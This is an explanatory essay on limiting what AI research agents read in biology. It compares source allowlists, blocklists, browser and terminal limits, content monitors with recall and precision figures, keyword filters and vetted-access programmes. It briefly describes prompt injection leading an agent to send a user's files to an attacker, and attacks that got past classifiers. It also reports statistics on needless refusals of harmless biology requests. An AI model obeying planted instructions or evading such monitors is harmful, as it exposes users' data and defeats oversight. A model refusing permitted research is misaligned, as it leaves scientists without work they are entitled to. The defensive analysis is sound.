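Software could do some of the paper-by-paper checking that would take a specialist thousands of hours. An operator with such software no longer has to apply one rule to a whole website. A domain list treats a page the same way regardless of the user, the tool or the question. A combined arrangement can show a methods section to a vetted virologist and withhold it from an anonymous user, or let the agent's browser open a page that its code can't download.

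Allowlists and blocklists are both based on the assumption that the website is the right thing to judge, but combined arrangements are not. Combined arrangements also let an operator choose w for each case, where w is the number of useful pages worth losing to exclude one hazardous page. The operator might set w high for a stranger asking about a pathogen and low for a hospital asking about diabetes.

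### Preferring sites without excluding the rest

ChatGPT's deep research lets the user choose for each task whether to limit the agent to a list of sites or have it favor them. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the agent searches only the sites the user lists unless a switch is on, in which case it also searches the rest of the web but gives the listed sites more weight. The user can change the permitted sources while the research is running.

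Preferring approved sources, without requiring them, is a reasonable way to handle poor evidence. The agent will tend to use a guideline over a blog but can still read the blog if nothing else covers the question. The effect may be modest, though. In the Icelandic test of questions about the European Union, most citations were to unlisted domains even when the prompt listed trusted ones.

Preferring approved sources does very little to protect against hazardous technical content, because the agent can still open every hazardous page. If only one page answers the question, the agent will probably read it however low it ranks.

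The switch is also a simple way to test an allowlist. A laboratory can ask the same question with the switch off and then on, and compare the sources at the end of each report. If the wider search adds only news stories, the list was probably good enough for that question. If it adds a clinical trial from a hospital that had been overlooked, the curator has a new source to review. Search results vary from run to run, so the test needs more than one question.

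### Different rules for the browser and the terminal

At launch, OpenAI let ChatGPT agent's browser visit any site not on a blocklist, but let its terminal download only images and selected datasets. OpenAI also limited the terminal to GET requests, which retrieve a page or file from a server, so its code couldn't submit a form.

OpenAI lists these limits among its defences against prompt injection. An agent that has read planted instructions might write code to send a user's files to an attacker, and the terminal's limits make that harder. Restricting the destinations matters as much as restricting the type of request, because a GET request can still carry private data in its URL.

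The browser had protections that depended on a person watching. The agent asked for confirmation before buying something or sending an email, and on sensitive sites, such as a logged-in email account, it paused if the user became inactive. Nobody could confirm hundreds of requests from a script this way, which is a good reason to give code a strict allowlist even when the agent can read freely.

This arrangement cuts scientists off from some data. The agent might read about a trial in its browser but be unable to fetch the trial's data from a university server with its code. An operator who copies this arrangement could restore much of the lost access by letting the browser pass files to the terminal, but the terminal's allowlist would then control only what the code fetches directly, and a harmful file could arrive through the browser.

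An approved list may work better for the databases an agent's code queries than for the websites the agent reads. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a free plugin that connects Codex to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. An operator could restrict the agent's code to a set like this and let its browser use the open web to find the theses and fisheries reports that no curator would have listed.

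Rules can also differ by action. Deep research can read documents in connected apps such as Google Drive, but doesn't use actions that would change them.

### Checks on the text itself

ChatGPT agent's two-stage monitor screened text by its content, regardless of which site it came from. A topic classifier passed any text about biology to a reasoning model, which checked whether it was dangerous.

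OpenAI divided biological content into three categories. "Weaponization" covers help with no likely legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the aim is a vaccine. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly equip anyone to do the laboratory work.

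Two measures describe how well a check like this works:

recall = dangerous items flagged ÷ all dangerous items

precision = dangerous items flagged ÷ all items flagged

Low recall lets dangerous text through, and low precision causes many false alarms. The topic classifier uses the same formulas, with "about biology" in place of "dangerous".

| Part of the monitor | Looks for | Recall | Precision |
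|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

OpenAI tuned the topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, accepting more false alarms as a result. This makes sense because a false alarm from the classifier only sends harmless text to the reasoning model, while anything the classifier misses gets no further review. A false alarm from the reasoning model, however, can block an answer that a scientist needs.

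The figures come from different test sets. The topic classifier's set resembled ordinary traffic, while the reasoning model's was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The reasoning model's recall on ordinary requests may therefore be higher than its figure.

The check's precision could easily be worse, because it depends on how common dangerous text is. A check that catches 83.8% of dangerous text and wrongly flags 5% of harmless text has a precision of 65% if one item in ten is dangerous, but only 14% if one in a hundred is.

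OpenAI published newer recall figures with GPT-5.6 in 2026. On a difficult set of biology examples, the whole monitoring system's recall was 94.8% overall, 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's output. If "overall" means that the system flagged either the prompt or the output, independent errors would have given about 98.7%. The reported 94.8% would then mean that the two checks tend to miss the same conversations.

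OpenAI did not report precision with these figures. A monitor's recall can rise simply because it flags more text, so higher recall alone doesn't show that it has become better at telling dangerous biology from harmless biology.

The evidence is better for the models' own refusals, which are separate from the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals on 69.6% of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.5 on 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 98.9%. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.8%, slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave much safer answers to dangerous requests.

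An operator without a monitor like OpenAI's might try a list of forbidden words. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested three word lists on CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers. They also used the lists to filter requests to a model, and tested the filter on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts.

| Word list | Papers removed | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
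|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.46% | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Chosen by people | 20.87% | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| All terms | 70.40% | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

Meng and Zhang designed the paper filter to clean training data. If an operator applied it to an agent's search results, the longest list would hide most of the coronavirus literature, probably a greater loss than a sensible allowlist would cause. In the prompt test, the same list missed 8 of the 30 harmful prompts. The test used only 60 prompts, but the pattern isn't surprising, since vaccine researchers and attackers use many of the same words.

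### Wider access for vetted users

Checking the text of a request can't establish who is asking or why. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that many requests are harmless from one person and harmful from another. For example, a vaccine researcher might well need to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone trying to make a virus evade immunity.

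A model can look in the conversation for clues about who is asking and why, but an attacker can invent a laboratory and a sympathetic purpose. Refusing all such questions would block legitimate researchers, while answering them all would let an attacker split a forbidden question into ordinary-looking parts. Wybitul concludes that deciding whether to answer requires hard-to-fake evidence from outside the conversation.

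Under the proposal, a developer would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what check, if any, each requires. Basic biology might need no check, gene-editing protocols an identity check, and the question about surface proteins a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse to provide anything in a restricted category until the user passed the check. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to knowledge instead of websites.

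The case for asking users to prove their identity is strongest for requests that a model would otherwise refuse. Users who prove it get an answer, and those who don't want to are no worse off than before. The case is weaker for material that anyone can get now, because honest users would have to take an extra step. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests to a general-purpose model. The share would be close to 100% for an agent in a virology laboratory.

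Wybitul's framework is untested, but OpenAI and Anthropic already run simpler versions. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It has since turned that programme into Trusted Access for Biology Research, which lets vetted organisations get more detailed answers to dual-use questions from its ordinary models. OpenAI still monitors use and blocks the highest-risk help.

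OpenAI also makes GPT-Rosalind, a separate series of models for life-science research, which it opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and didn't apply automatic real-time blocking. The model still refuses requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI looks for signs of misuse afterwards. But vetting is the main safeguard and has largely replaced refusals and real-time blocking, so a mistake in vetting matters more.

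Anthropic offers vetted and unvetted users the same underlying model under different names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the version with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

This access is recent, since Anthropic was still limiting most biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models in August 2026. Exceptions can also depend on the project instead of the person. For example, Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease grants that work likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for an exemption.

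These programmes mainly change what a model will answer. An operator could use the same vetting to decide what an agent may read, for example by giving verified virologists a longer allowlist or a less strict page check. OpenAI can also move an account that looks suspicious to a more restrictive setting, and it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when that setting is on.

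### A review of vaccine candidates

Suppose a public health doctor asks an agent to review the vaccine candidates for a dangerous virus, covering which ones exist, how far each has got in development and how well each protects people.

This invented case has twelve candidates. Journals and trial registries cover nine of them. Two appear only in preprints, and one only in a report on a foreign health ministry's website. The maker of one of the nine announced on its site last month that it had stopped the trial. One journal paper reports useful results but also explains in detail how the researchers grew the virus, and a university repository has a copy of the paper.

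The strict allowlist contains PubMed Central, a trial registry, the World Health Organization and several publishers. The blocklist contains social networks and known extremist sites. In the combined arrangement, the browser prioritizes sites on the allowlist but can search any site not on the blocklist, and the terminal can download data only from the trial registry. Software checks each page before the model reads it and checks the answer before the doctor sees it. Vetted users get a less strict check.

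| Material | Strict allowlist | Blocklist | Combined arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine candidates in journals and registries | Finds | Finds | Finds |
| Three candidates elsewhere | Refuses | Finds | Finds and labels as outside the preferred sites |
| News of the stopped trial | Refuses | Finds | Finds and labels |
| Extremist site | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Growth method in the journal | Leaves to another safeguard | Leaves to another safeguard | Page check withholds it from unvetted users |
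| Growth method in the repository | Refuses | Leaves to another safeguard | Page check withholds it from unvetted users |

The table assumes that the agent searches well and the checks make no mistakes. Under the allowlist, the doctor gets a review that covers nine candidates and describes a cancelled one as active. The allowlist also lets the growth method through because the journal is an approved source. The blocklist gives a fuller review but relies on the model's refusals and any monitoring to stop both copies of the method. The combined arrangement gives the fuller review and can remove the dangerous passage while keeping the paper's trial results.

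Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the agent reads 200 pages, and four contain a hazardous passage. If the page check has an independent 83.8% chance of catching each one, it has a 49% chance of catching all four. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages, the review loses about ten useful ones. If it flagged 43%, the rate at which Meng and Zhang's strictest filter blocked safe prompts, the review would lose about 84 and could easily be worse than a review produced with the allowlist. The check on the final answer gives another chance to catch a hazardous passage, but it can't restore a useful page that the model never read.

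Suppose the doctor then asks why one vaccine candidate is so hard to manufacture. The full answer may involve growing the virus. Anthropic gives live vaccines as its most obvious example of this difficulty, because making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against. An unvetted doctor might get a general explanation or a refusal, while a vetted vaccine laboratory could get more detail.

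A source list has little influence on that outcome. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it still sent virology requests to Opus 5, a less capable model. A doctor without special access could therefore have received a weaker review because the subject was virology, even with every useful source available.

### Objections to adding layers

A combined arrangement has more parts to maintain. An operator with three tools, two classes of user and three kinds of task has 18 combinations to test. Fifty questions for each would make 900, and someone would have to rerun them whenever a provider changed a model or a setting. A small laboratory might do better with a plain allowlist that someone checks.

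Classifiers also fail under deliberate attack. UK government testers found seven attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent that each worked across many forbidden requests. OpenAI patched all seven, but an operator that builds its own page check is unlikely to have testers that good. Classifiers can also be too cautious. Specialists with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions while testing the agent, 25 of which reported needless caution in safe conversations about biology.

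Identity checks are only part of the burden of vetting. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development among the approved uses, but applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The terms also describe channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for them. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A pharmaceutical company already has staff for this, but a two-person laboratory or an independent researcher probably doesn't.

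Wybitul adds that certificates aren't available everywhere, which could shut out honest researchers in some countries, and suggests approving them manually in the meantime. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a privacy risk. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which could worry a laboratory with an unpublished vaccine design. The company is developing a way to run this monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

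Vetting is much better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. A vetted scientist could misuse their access, or someone could steal their account. These risks are a good reason to keep some checks on vetted users, as Trusted Access does, although the checks will sometimes interrupt the research that vetting was meant to allow.

Layers can also conflict. For example, the page check may flag a passage in a journal the curator has approved, when the user has passed vetting. If any layer can refuse, three layers that each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless material would together refuse about 14% of it, assuming independent errors. If vetting overrides the page check, anyone who steals a vetted account can access everything. Wybitul suggests refusing when the classifier is confident and otherwise allowing the answer with extra logging and review. That seems sensible for borderline material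 but too lenient for the most dangerous.

It may be unclear who is responsible for the result. Under OpenAI's terms, most customers must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if someone uses the approved access in breach of the terms. This leaves harder cases unresolved, such as a harmful passage that a journal published, a curator approved and a classifier missed. The people who set the rules may also disagree, and OpenAI acknowledges that its policy boundaries can conflict with expert assessments of dual-use technology.

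An operator can at least decide in advance which layer takes precedence, name someone to settle disputes and record which layer caused each refusal. Without that record, a doctor whose review omits a vaccine candidate can't tell whether the source list, the page check or a poor search caused the omission.
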